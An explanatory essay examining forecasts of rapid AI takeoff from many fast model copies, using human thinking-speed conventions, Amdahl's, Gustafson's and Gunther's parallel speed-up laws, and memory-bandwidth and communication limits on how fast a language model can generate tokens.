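# Physical and parallelism limits on running many fast copies of an AI system

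## The argument from fast and numerous copies

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. Whoever holds the file can load it onto many computers and run many copies at once, and can often make each copy work faster with more or better hardware. A new human researcher, by contrast, takes decades to raise and educate, and no researcher can think at ten times the usual rate. Several forecasts of very fast AI progress rest on this difference, and they depend heavily on their figures for how fast each copy runs and how many copies there are.

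The forecasts concern takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how long takeoff would last, as *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, explains. Chips, electricity and signal travel time limit how fast copies can run and how many can run at once, and the nature of the work limits how much they can get done together.

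### The premises

In its simplest form the argument has five steps.

1. At some point an AI system matches a good human researcher at AI research.
2. That system runs faster than a person thinks.
3. The chips that trained the system can run very many copies of it at the same time.
4. The AI labour available for research therefore equals the number of copies times the speed of each copy.
5. AI progress speeds up in proportion to that labour.

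Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers trains such a system and runs 100,000 copies at 10 times human speed. It gains the labour of a million researchers, and by step 5 its research goes about a thousand times faster.

Hardly anyone who relies on the argument accepts step 5 as it stands. In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional company runs 300,000 copies of its model at about 50 times human speed, the equivalent of 15 million people. This speeds up algorithmic progress (finding methods that get more ability out of the same computing power) only about 50-fold, because the company lacks the computing power to run all the experiments its AI researchers could propose. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, expects a million times more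 research effort to make progress about ten times faster. Both forecasts still end in superintelligence within a year or a few years. The dispute is over how far the speed-up in progress falls short of the increase in labour, and whether the labour estimates are right.

### Speed and number as two kinds of advantage

Bostrom gave the two advantages separate names. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, takes this definition from Bostrom's book. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects and, according to Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's corporations and scientific fields are already collections of intellects, so a collective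 that only matched them would not qualify. Bostrom also described a quality superintelligence, which does intellectual work that people cannot in practice do at all. The argument from copies does not need a quality superintelligence at the start, though its proponents expect one to emerge eventually.

Speeding up a mind has different effects from adding more minds. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading guide's notes on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. A collective needs a task that can be divided, spends effort on communication between the parts, and has no single member as fast as a comparable speed superintelligence. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable collective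 at anything. It discusses one possible exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but argues that a single fast system could try different approaches at different times.

Step 4 of the argument assumes that ten copies at human speed provide the same amount of labour as one copy at ten times human speed. This is roughly right for sorting a million documents, but badly wrong for a proof in which every line depends on the previous one.

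### How a language model runs on a chip

The systems in these forecasts are large language models or their descendants. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A common rule of thumb for English is four tokens to three words. The model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that are set during training and ordinarily stay fixed while the model is in use. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

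The weights are arranged in layers, and the output of each layer is the input to the next. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, ordinarily produces one new token. Engineers measure the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight, so GPT-3 needs about 350 billion FLOP per token.

When a model reads its prompt, the chips can process all the tokens in parallel because the text already exists. The model has to generate new tokens one at a time, since each depends on the ones before it, so a thousand new tokens take a thousand forward passes in sequence. Engineers call this generation phase decode. A copy's serial speed is the number of tokens per second it generates during decode.

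Serial speed matters for reasoning as well as for producing text. AI 2027 explains that a conventional language model can pass the result of a late layer back to an early layer only by writing a token, which carries less than 17 bits if the vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. A chain of reasoning with more sequential steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through text, so the model can complete it no faster than it can write.

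During decode, the chips also store intermediate results for all the earlier text so that they don't have to recompute them for every token. This store is called the KV cache (short for "keys" and "values"). Each copy has its own KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. The weights are the same for every copy, so many copies can share one set. This lets operators serve copies in a batch, with a single forward pass advancing every copy in the batch by one token. Throughput is the total number of tokens that a set of chips generates per second across all its copies.

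The relevant properties of a chip are its rate of arithmetic, the size of its memory, and its memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which it can read that memory. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and has about 80 gigabytes of memory, which has to hold weights and caches. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute supplement to the scenario, treats total bandwidth as the most direct measure of a chip's performance in running models, because the chip has to load weights and cache afresh for each token it generates. Dean puts the H100's bandwidth at about 3.6 terabytes per second.

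### From chips to researchers

The argument for very many copies starts from the compute used in training. Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT 2030 look like*, pointed out that an organisation that has just trained a model still has the chips it used, and that training takes far more arithmetic than any single use of the model. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per forward pass, the same arithmetic would generate about 900 billion tokens. Steinhardt assumed that a person thinks at 500 tokens per minute, so this is about 3,400 years of thought. For a 2030 model, he forecast 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million.

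A blog post by devrandom (2024), *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, reaches a similar scale using figures for actual hardware. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 24,000 H100s. One H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens per second from that model, enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens per second each, so the whole cluster could run 1.2 million copies. The post assumes that the same ratio would hold for a model of human-level ability, and concludes that a collective superintelligence would probably follow as soon as training was complete. One commenter objected to this conclusion that the world already contains eight billion human minds, so the effect of another million or so needs its own argument. Others doubted that a million identical copies would work together as well as a million different people, since the copies might share the same blind spots.

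Aschenbrenner gives the largest estimate, about 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents" by 2027, and explains the calculation in a footnote. He assumes a fleet with the capacity of tens of millions of A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100, at a cost of about one dollar per chip per hour. He converts dollars into tokens using the price of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, which cost three cents per thousand tokens, or one dollar for about 33,000. Thirty million chips would therefore generate about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens per minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output equals the thinking of somewhat under 200 million people. He sets aside half the chips for experiments, which reduces the total to about 100 million.

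The calculation assumes that a token from the best model of 2027 will cost about as much to generate as one from the best model of 2024. Aschenbrenner defends this by pointing to the steep fall in prices up to then, and says the exact figures matter little beyond showing that the claim is plausible. But he is not careful enough with his unit, the human-equivalent. It measures throughput, which already includes speed, so a copy that runs at five times human speed counts as five human-equivalents. Yet he also expects 100 million automated researchers, *each* running at 100 times human speed, soon after automation begins. That is a hundred times as much labour as the chips supply in his first calculation. To reach this figure, he assumes that the automated researchers will quickly find a way to make their own software run 10 or 100 times faster.

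Aschenbrenner makes a smaller mistake of the same kind when he estimates what the fleet could do without any such gain. He suggests trading copies for speed, and ends up with about a million copies at about 100 times human speed. The product is still 100 million, so he treats the trade as if it lost no throughput. But under the rule he borrows from Steinhardt, the chips would lose four fifths of their throughput in this case, so the fleet should be nearer 200,000 copies at that speed than a million.

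### How fast does a person think?

Every figure of the form "N times human speed" is a measured quantity, tokens per second, divided by a guess at how fast people think, and the guesses differ widely. Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, and a chart in AI 2027 marks human thinking speed at 10 words per second, or about 800 tokens per minute. Aschenbrenner uses an eighth of that, 100 tokens per minute, a rough estimate that he invites readers to check against their own internal monologue.

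Steinhardt is the only one of the three who gathers measurements. People speak at about 160 words per minute and read at about 300. He found two figures for thought in one study of inner speech. People appear to think in flashes of a few words, at about 380 words per minute, or about 4,200 if those flashes are written out as full sentences. Steinhardt chose 380 because it is close to the figures for reading and listening. The table compares each rate with a model that generates 300 tokens per second, assuming four tokens for every three words.

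| Measure of human speed | Tokens per minute | 300 tokens per second, as a multiple of human speed | Tokens per second needed for "50 times human speed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 100 | 180 | 83 |
| Speaking | 213 | 84 | 178 |
| Reading | 400 | 45 | 333 |
| Thought in flashes (Steinhardt) | 500 | 36 | 417 |
| Thinking speed in AI 2027 | 800 | 23 | 667 |
| Thought in full sentences | 5,600 | 3 | 4,667 |

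So the same model on the same chips is 23 times as fast as a person by one forecast's convention and 180 times as fast by another's. At 800 tokens per minute per person, Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers become about 12 million. The number of tokens per word is also uncertain. Steinhardt himself suspected that two tokens per word might be closer to the truth than four tokens per three words, and at that ratio the model in the AI 2027 row would run at 15 times human speed.

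These calculations, however, understate the headcounts in one respect. They count a year of thought as 8,760 hours, but a full-time employee works only about 2,000 hours a year. Measured in working years, each headcount would be about four times larger.

These speed comparisons don't account for the quality of the tokens. In April 2023 Steinhardt and a colleague timed a range of models. GPT-4, the best of them, generated 493 tokens per minute, almost exactly his human benchmark. Its weaker predecessor GPT-3.5 generated 1,641. A tiny open model with 70 million parameters reached nearly 32,000, which would make it more than 60 times as fast as a person, although it could do almost none of a researcher's work. Comparing token speeds is useful only when both systems can do the task, and even then their tokens may not be equivalent. Steinhardt notes that a model's output is often finished writing,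 such as computer code, which a person would take far longer to produce than to think about. But models are also wordy, and each of their words tends to accomplish less than one of ours. He suggests picturing a "sped-up worker" with an unfamiliar mix of skills rather than a sped-up human.

A change in design could make the count even harder to interpret. In AI 2027, the later models stop reasoning in text and instead pass long lists of numbers from the last layers back to the first, which could carry over a thousand times as much information as a token. The speed of such a system could still be measured in forward passes per second, but not in words per second.

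The scenario's dates also warrant caution. Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, but that the median had moved later by the time they published. Nearly everyone on the team still saw the scenario's year as one of the most likely. The figures for speed and copies are likewise best read as one possible set of values.

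Tokens per second, copies per chip and FLOP are quantities that one can calculate or measure, and it is safer to reason in them for as long as possible before converting to people. The argument then comes down to these questions:

- How much can extra workers shorten a job when part of it will not divide?
- What sets the top speed of a single copy?
- By what methods can an operator raise that speed, and what do they cost in throughput?
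- How many copies can a given stock of chips run, at what speed and with how much text in memory?
- How much electricity do they need, how much heat do they give off, and how long do signals take to cross the machine?
- If a copy writes ten times faster, how much sooner does it finish a whole task, including the tests, tools and people it has to wait for?
- How well can thousands of copies share out a piece of research?
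- How far can more chips shorten the training of a successor?
- How much faster does AI progress go when AI labour grows a thousandfold or a millionfold?
- After all these deductions, how fast a takeoff can copies and speed still support?

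## The laws of parallel speed-up

Since the 1960s, computer engineers have studied how much faster many processors can finish a job when part of it cannot be divided among them. Their formulas are the same whether the workers are processors, people or copies of an AI model.

### A fixed job: Amdahl's law

Suppose one worker finishes a job in one unit of time. A share s of the job, called the serial fraction, keeps only one worker busy however many are available. The rest, 1 − s, divides evenly. With N workers the serial part still takes s, and the rest takes (1 − s)/N. The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new one:

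S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of the job is serial, 1,000 workers need 0.05 + 0.00095 of the time one worker would take, so they finish 19.6 times as fast. Twenty workers would finish 10.3 times as fast. As the number of workers N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up S approaches 1/s, where s is the serial fraction, so no number of workers can speed up this job by a factor of more than 20.

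The law is named after Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, who argued for it without an equation in a short conference paper (Amdahl, 1967). He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed in routine use were "housekeeping", such as moving data around, and that this work seemed to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but would very probably not cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort to speed up parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

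Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that Amdahl's formula also gave an upper bound on the gains of small teams of AI agents in coding tests. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same equation to people working with AI agents, with human judgement on unfamiliar problems as the serial fraction. If 5% of a project has to wait for a person to think, adding agents can't speed it up more than 20 times.

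### A fixed time: Gustafson's law

Twenty-one years later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from Sandia National Laboratories that seemed to contradict the law. On a machine with 1,024 processors, three physics and engineering programs with serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8% ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster than on one processor. Amdahl's formula would give speed-ups of about 110 to 200.

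Gustafson explained that people with a bigger machine use it to run a bigger problem. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, and keep the running time about the same. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while the serial part, such as loading the program, hardly grows.

His formula, which he credits to his colleague E. Barsis, therefore starts from the parallel run. Let that run take one unit of time, with a share s′ of it spent on serial work and the remaining 1 − s′ spent with all N workers busy. A single worker would need s′ for the serial part and N times as long for the rest, so

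S = s′ + (1 − s′)N

With s′ = 5% and 1,000 workers, the speed-up is 0.05 + 950, or about 950 times. The single-worker run is hypothetical, since nobody would attempt a job that size with one processor.

The two laws agree when the serial share is defined the same way. In Gustafson's example, one worker would need 950.05 units of time, of which 0.05 is serial. By Amdahl's definition the serial fraction is therefore 0.0053%, and his formula gives the same speed-up of 950. The two "5%" figures describe different jobs. Amdahl's law gives how much sooner a given job will finish, and Gustafson's gives how much more work fits into a given time.

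Takeoff forecasts contain claims of both kinds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a decade brings more technological progress than 300 years would at the usual pace. Amdahl's law is the right test for this claim, which is about finishing a given body of work about 30 times sooner. If more than a thirtieth of that work had to go on at its old pace, it would take longer than a decade. Aschenbrenner's 100 million researcher-equivalents are a quantity of thinking per hour, so Gustafson's law suits that claim better.

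Gustafson's law, however, helps only when there is extra work worth doing. A finer grid nearly always improves a simulation, but extra lines of research may duplicate each other or lead nowhere. *The Novelty Bottleneck* predicts that additional agents will solve more routine problems but won't solve new ones any sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a growing population of AI researchers would take the most divisible tasks first, leaving less divisible ones for those added later. A takeoff also requires particular steps to be finished in order, because someone has to find a better training method, test it and train the next model with it before that model can contribute. More workers can widen the search at each stage, but Amdahl's law still limits how much they can shorten it.

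### When extra workers reduce output: Gunther's law

In both formulas an extra worker may add very little but never does harm. Managers of software projects know otherwise. Frederick Brooks's rule, from *The Mythical Man-Month*, is that adding people to a late project makes it later. Neil Gunther's universal scalability law allows for this. In the notation of *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008), the output of N workers, as a multiple of one worker's output, is

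C = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

The α term represents the delay from workers waiting for something that only one of them can use at a time. When β = 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with α as the serial fraction. The β term represents the delay from keeping workers consistent with one another, for instance when many of them edit the same records. It grows with the number of pairs of workers, roughly as the square of N, so it eventually outweighs the other terms. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) shows that output peaks at N = √((1 − α)/β) and falls beyond that point.

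The table takes α = 0.02 and β = 0.0001.

| Workers | Output with β = 0 (Amdahl) | Output with β = 0.0001 (Gunther) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 25 | 22 |
| 99 | 33 | 25 |
| 200 | 40 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 49.8 | 0.98 |

Output peaks near 99 workers, at about 25 times that of one worker. Ten thousand workers get slightly less done than one. The two columns are almost the same at ten workers, so a trial with a small team would show little sign of the peak.

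Losing a fixed fraction of each worker's output is much less serious. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts Amdahl's law to AI agents by multiplying N by an efficiency below 1, partly because agents coordinate in natural language, which is less precise than the protocols processors use. At an efficiency of one half, 1,000 agents do the work of 500, but with a serial fraction of 5%, the speed-up falls only from 19.6 to 19.3.

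β is an input to the formula, and its value for AI copies depends on how they work together. An organisation can lower it. A thousand workers who all have to agree with one another form 499,500 pairs, while a thousand who deal only with a coordinator need about a thousand channels (though they may then have to queue for the coordinator, which raises α). If β fell a hundredfold in the example, the peak would move to about 990 workers and 45 times the output of one. Gunther's derivation also assumes that all the workers make their requests at once. He models them as machines that break down at the same moment and wait for one repairman, and he notes that workers whose requests come at different times can do better than the law predicts.

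### The longest chain of steps

Amdahl's law assumes that a job has one part that only a single worker can do and another that all workers can share equally. Most jobs don't divide so cleanly, so computer scientists describe them with two quantities. The work is the total number of steps. The span, or depth, is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step needs the result of the previous one. If every step takes one unit of time, N workers need at least work/N units, and also at least as many units as the span. The speed-up over a single worker therefore can't exceed work divided by span.

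A job of 10,000 one-hour steps whose longest chain of dependent steps has 100 steps needs at least 200 hours with 50 workers, and at least 100 hours with a thousand or even a million. These limits are nearly achievable. If no worker stands idle while a step is ready, the job takes at most the total work divided by the number of workers, plus the time for the longest chain, which is 110 hours for a thousand workers.

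A job can have a long span even if it has no serial part where only one worker can be busy. Ten separate chains of 1,000 steps can keep ten workers busy from start to finish, but the speed-up can't exceed 10 because the steps in each chain must run in order.

Some problems appear to have inherently long chains of dependent steps. Examples in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) include simulations of physical systems and decisions that depend on the outcome of earlier decisions. The economist Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI gives a more practical example in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they will not manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably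 over several rounds. He adds that better tools can shorten the chain. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers run tests in parallel.

### Adding speed to the formula

Amdahl's law has a term for the number of workers and none for how fast each of them works. An AI copy may think much faster than a person, which shortens serial thinking as well as divisible thinking. It doesn't shorten the time that a test takes to run or a colleague takes to reply. To separate these effects, divide the time that one person would need for a job into three shares that add up to 1:

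- w, the outside wait, spent on tools, tests, experiments or other people;
- s, the serial thinking, which only one worker at a time can do;
- p, the divisible thinking.

If N copies each think k times as fast as the person, then

time = w + (s + p/N)/k

and the speed-up is 1 divided by this time. Amdahl's single serial fraction would have lumped w and s together.

Suppose w = 0.10, s = 0.20 and p = 0.70, with 1,000 copies at 50 times human speed. The thinking takes (0.20 + 0.0007)/50, or about 0.004 of the original time, but the outside wait still takes 0.10. The job therefore finishes about 9.6 times faster, even though N times k is 50,000. The table varies one parameter at a time, except that when w changes, s and p also change to keep their ratio of 2 to 7.

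| Outside wait | Copies | Speed of each copy | Speed-up of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 1 | 50 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 50 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 69 |
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 224 |

These shares are invented, and better ones would have to come from measuring real tasks. But for any shares, the speed-up can never exceed 1/w, whatever N and k are. If there is no outside wait, the speed-up is at least k, because even the serial thinking goes k times faster. In this example, one fast copy also does far better than a thousand slow ones, which is another reason not to treat copies and speed as interchangeable.

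The formula leaves out time spent on coordination, so it overstates the speed-up for large teams. The omission hardly matters in this example. If coordination limited the speed-up on the divisible part to 25 times, as in the example for Gunther's law, the whole job would still run about 9.6 times faster, because nearly all the remaining time is outside wait. The formula also assumes a fixed wait, but a laboratory with spare chips could run several experiments at once, and better researchers might need fewer experiments.

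### Amdahl's law in the takeoff debate

The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies Amdahl's law to the AI 2027 scenario's forecast of AI research speed. In the scenario, research goes 250 times faster than with humans alone once there is a "superintelligent AI researcher", and 2,000 times faster once AI is far better than people at every cognitive task. But AI research consists of many different activities, according to the post. If AI gives little help with ten of them, and those ten make up 1% of the workload, progress can go at most 100 times faster.

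A commenter named Ryan answered that the forecast's milestones rule this case out. Its "superhuman AI researcher" is at least as good as the best human researchers, and in his example it is also 30 times faster. Even if 1% of the work could not be divided at all, that part would also go 30 times faster, and the limit on the speed-up would rise from 100 to 3,000. In pure mathematics, he argued, a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, should make progress more than 1,000 times faster. Any tighter limit on AI research would have to come from scarce computing power for experiments, or from something else other than the researchers' thinking.

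The disagreement is over where the 1% belongs in the three-part formula. The limit is 100 at any speed if the 1% is outside wait, and 100 times k if it is serial thinking. The poster accepted that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones, but still expected that for some time AI would not be competent at some activities, and that neither speed nor numbers would help with those. Ryan replied that this affects how long the milestone takes to arrive, but no longer applies once it has. Ryan seems right about that, given the definition, but the post gives good reasons to doubt that an AI system meeting the definition will arrive as early as the scenario has it.

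The post quotes a different answer from the AI 2027 team. If AI chose much better experiments, fewer would be needed, so research could go more than twice as fast even if half of researchers' time went to implementing experiments and AI did not speed up that work at all. The poster fairly objected that not every bottleneck can be worked around this way, but the example does show that research is not quite the fixed amount of work that Amdahl's law assumes.

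*Hyperbolic takeoff*, an earlier post that fits an accelerating growth curve to AI and the world economy, assumes that an AI system could extend its abilities partly by acquiring more processors. A commenter asked why Amdahl's law did not apply. The poster agreed that it did, but denied having claimed that adding processors could speed up a program indefinitely. People can also replace a program with one that can do more of its work in parallel. Designers of language models did this when they replaced recurrent networks, which have to process a training text in sequence, with transformers, which can process all of it in parallel during training.

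A law that limits the speed-up of a fixed job does not by itself cap growth, because growth consists of one job after another. Suppose each new generation of AI takes at least a month to produce, however many workers there are, and is twice as capable as the last by some measure. Capability by that measure can still grow about 4,000-fold in a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats such a minimum time per generation as a likely limit. With such a limit, growth speeds up while AI takes over the research, then settles into a steady exponential at machine speed until something else ends it.

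## What limits the speed of one copy

The formula for fast copies took k, the speed of each copy, as given. For a language model that writes one token per forward pass, k depends on how long each pass takes. A copy that writes 100 tokens per second has ten milliseconds for each pass.

Llama 3 70B, the Meta model in devrandom's estimate, has 80 layers. In each layer, the model multiplies lists of numbers by large matrices of weights in four sequential steps. The first step prepares for attention, which draws on the earlier text, and the second processes the output of attention. The other two make up the feed-forward block, which holds most of the weights. At each step, a chip has to read the matrix from memory and multiply. If several chips share the model, each holds a slice of every matrix and gets only a partial result, so the chips have to add up their partial results, an operation called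 an all-reduce, before any of them can continue. After 320 steps, four in each layer, the model picks a token and starts again from the first layer.

### Reading the weights

A single chip needs no all-reduces, but it can't finish a pass before it has read all the weights. So for one copy

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights

At the common precision of 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes. An H100 reading 3.3 terabytes per second can read all the weights in 4.8 milliseconds, which allows about 206 tokens per second. Llama 3 70B takes 140 gigabytes, more than one H100 can hold. If the chip had enough memory, each pass would take 42 milliseconds, and it could generate 24 tokens per second.

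The arithmetic for that pass, 140 billion FLOP, would take the same chip only 0.14 milliseconds. *LLM Inference Unveiled* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same imbalance for a smaller Llama model on an Nvidia A6000. Decode needs about one operation for each byte read from memory. The A6000 can do 155 trillion operations per second, but at that ratio its memory delivers enough data for only 768 billion, about half a percent of that rate.

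The chip can use the idle time to serve other copies, because one reading of the weights is enough for the whole batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a paper from Epoch AI, works out how far this goes. Let n be the number of weights, W their size in bytes, B the memory bandwidth, C the chip's rate of arithmetic and b the batch size. Reading takes W/B, whatever the batch size. Arithmetic takes 2nb/C, which grows with every added copy. The two are equal when

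b = (W/n) × C / (2B)

For two-byte weights on an H100, this batch size is 10<sup>15</sup> / (3.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 300 copies. By this calculation, a copy running alone is no faster than one sharing the chip with up to 299 others.

The chip also has to read every copy's KV cache on each pass. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that the cache of Llama 3 70B reaches 43 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens, so at that length even a copy running alone would have 31% more to read. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of the many feed-forward blocks ("experts") in a layer. For these models, a small batch does make each copy faster, because the chip reads fewer experts on each pass. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, plus one that all tokens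 share, so a single copy needs only 1/32 of the 256 experts' weights on each pass. If experts are selected independently for each copy, Erdil's formula gives the expected share of those weights that b copies need as 1 − (1 − 1/32)<sup>b</sup>, which is 64% for 32 copies and 96% for 100.

Chips with slow memory come close to the reading bound, but chips with fast memory fall well short of it. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, running one copy at a time. With Qwen-2.5-7B and a short text, an L4, which reads 300 gigabytes per second, reached 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows. An H100, which has 11 times the L4's bandwidth, reached 27% and ran only about four times as fast as the L4. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports a similar result for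 desktop machines with slow memory (273 gigabytes per second), where decoding took only 1.12 to 1.27 times as long as the minimum reading time.

Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to launch overhead. The chip runs each operation as a small program called a kernel, and an ordinary processor has to start each one, about 280 per token for this model. On an L4, kernels run long enough for the processor to start the next one in time, but on an H100 they finish sooner and the chip has to wait. Chen tested this by recording the whole sequence of kernels once and replaying it as a unit. This cut the H100's time per token from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds but barely changed the L4's.

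Launch overhead accounts for only about 30% of the gap. The reading bound for this case is 4.6 milliseconds, and even with the replay the H100 reached only 39% of the speed that bound allows. The 27% figure is too pessimistic for a well-engineered service, because production software already uses the replay technique and Chen limits the findings to small models in a standard PyTorch setup.

### Combining partial results

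*SiFAR* (2026) explains that operators traditionally split a model across chips because it would not fit on one. Splitting also pools the chips' memory bandwidth, so if ten chips each read a tenth of the weights, the reading takes a tenth of the time. Steinhardt's rule for trading copies against speed, which Aschenbrenner borrowed, follows from this kind of reasoning. Under the rule, each halving of throughput buys four times the serial speed. Erdil points out that if this held, companies could serve their models much faster than they do. He attributes the gap to the time spent on all-reduces, the steps in which chips combine their partial results.

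Erdil starts with chips linked in a ring, where each passes data to its neighbour. With R chips, adding up the partial results takes R − 1 hops, and giving every chip the totals takes another R − 1. The whole operation, called an all-reduce, takes 2(R − 1)t, where t is the hop time, or the delay for one message between neighbouring chips. Erdil uses a hop time of one microsecond, based on Nvidia's information about its fastest protocol.

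When a large number of chips, N, share a model, it is most efficient to cut each matrix into a grid of blocks. Each all-reduce then involves only about √N chips instead of all N, but all four steps in a layer need one. With few chips, operators can slice the matrices in a simpler way that needs only two all-reduces per layer.

Let L be the number of layers and r the number of all-reduces per layer. For any batch small enough that arithmetic doesn't hold things up, the time per token is

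T = L × r × t × 2(√N − 1) + W / (N × B)

As the number of chips grows, the time spent on messages (the first term) increases and the time spent reading weights (the second term) decreases.

### The best number of chips

To find the number of chips that minimises T, Erdil differentiates with respect to N and sets the result to zero:

L × r × t / √N = W / (N² × B)

Multiplying both sides by N² and dividing by L × r × t gives N<sup>3/2</sup> = W / (L × r × t × B), so the best number of chips is

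N* = (W / (L × r × t × B))<sup>2/3</sup>

Putting this back into the formula for T gives the shortest possible time per token:

T* = 3 × (L × r × t)<sup>2/3</sup> × (W/B)<sup>1/3</sup> − 2 × L × r × t

For Llama 3 70B on H100s, L × r × t is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds. W/B, the time one chip would need to read all the weights, is 42.4 milliseconds. This is about 133 times as long, which gives 133<sup>2/3</sup> = 26 chips. With 26 chips, the messages take 0.32 × 2 × (√26 − 1) = 2.62 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 42.4/26 = 1.63 milliseconds. The total is about 4.26 milliseconds per token, or 235 tokens per second (Erdil's figure is 234).

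The table applies the formula to other numbers of chips.

| H100s | Messages (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 10.6 | 89 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 5.30 | 154 |
| 16 | 1.92 | 2.65 | 219 |
| 26 | 2.62 | 1.63 | 235 |
| 64 | 4.48 | 0.66 | 194 |
| 256 | 9.60 | 0.17 | 102 |

Going from 4 chips to 26 raises the speed 2.6 times. Beyond that, each added chip adds more messaging time than it saves in reading time, and 256 chips are barely faster than four. Output peaks and then falls, as in Gunther's law. The formula exaggerates the fall because, as Erdil points out, an operator with enough chips would replace the ring with a tree-shaped network, in which the number of hops grows much more slowly.

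Erdil does the same calculation for five models.

| Model | Maximum tokens per second | Best number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 966 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 234 | 26 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 148 | 42 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 86 | 79 |
| GPT-4 (design as reported by outsiders) | 56 | 173 |

These models date from 2020 to 2024 and the H100 from 2022, so the table is not a guide to speeds in late 2026. Developers of the leading models mostly don't publish the sizes and layer counts used in the formula. The table does show that speed depends heavily on model size. AI 2027 equates human speed with 800 tokens per minute, so Llama 3 8B could run at 72 times human speed and GPT-4 at about four times. Only the smallest model reaches the 667 tokens per second required for the scenario's "50 times".

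For large models the first term of T* dominates, so doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by about a fifth, while halving the hop time cuts it by more than a third. Adding layers slows a model more than widening them, because each extra layer adds all-reduces as well as weights. Larger models tend to be deeper as well as wider, with the number of layers growing roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights. Substituting this into T* gives a time per token proportional to the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 100 times as many weights would run at a tenth of the speed.

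### How well the formula fits

Erdil checks the square-root rule against two sets of measurements. In 2022, Google engineers reported best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Scaling up from the smallest model, the rule gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. In 2024, the fastest service on Nvidia chips ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second. From that speed, the rule gives 135 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model, and the fastest service reached about 150. It gives 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model, which Erdil says is also consistent with the speeds on offer.

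These checks test how speed varies with model size more than they test the absolute speed. The services reached 41% of the formula's maximum for the 8-billion model and 64% for the 70-billion one. Erdil expected them to fall short, partly because companies may prefer to run a model more slowly and cheaply. He also warns against giving the fit too much weight, because several factors he leaves out should slow large models down more than the rule predicts, and they seem to cancel out.

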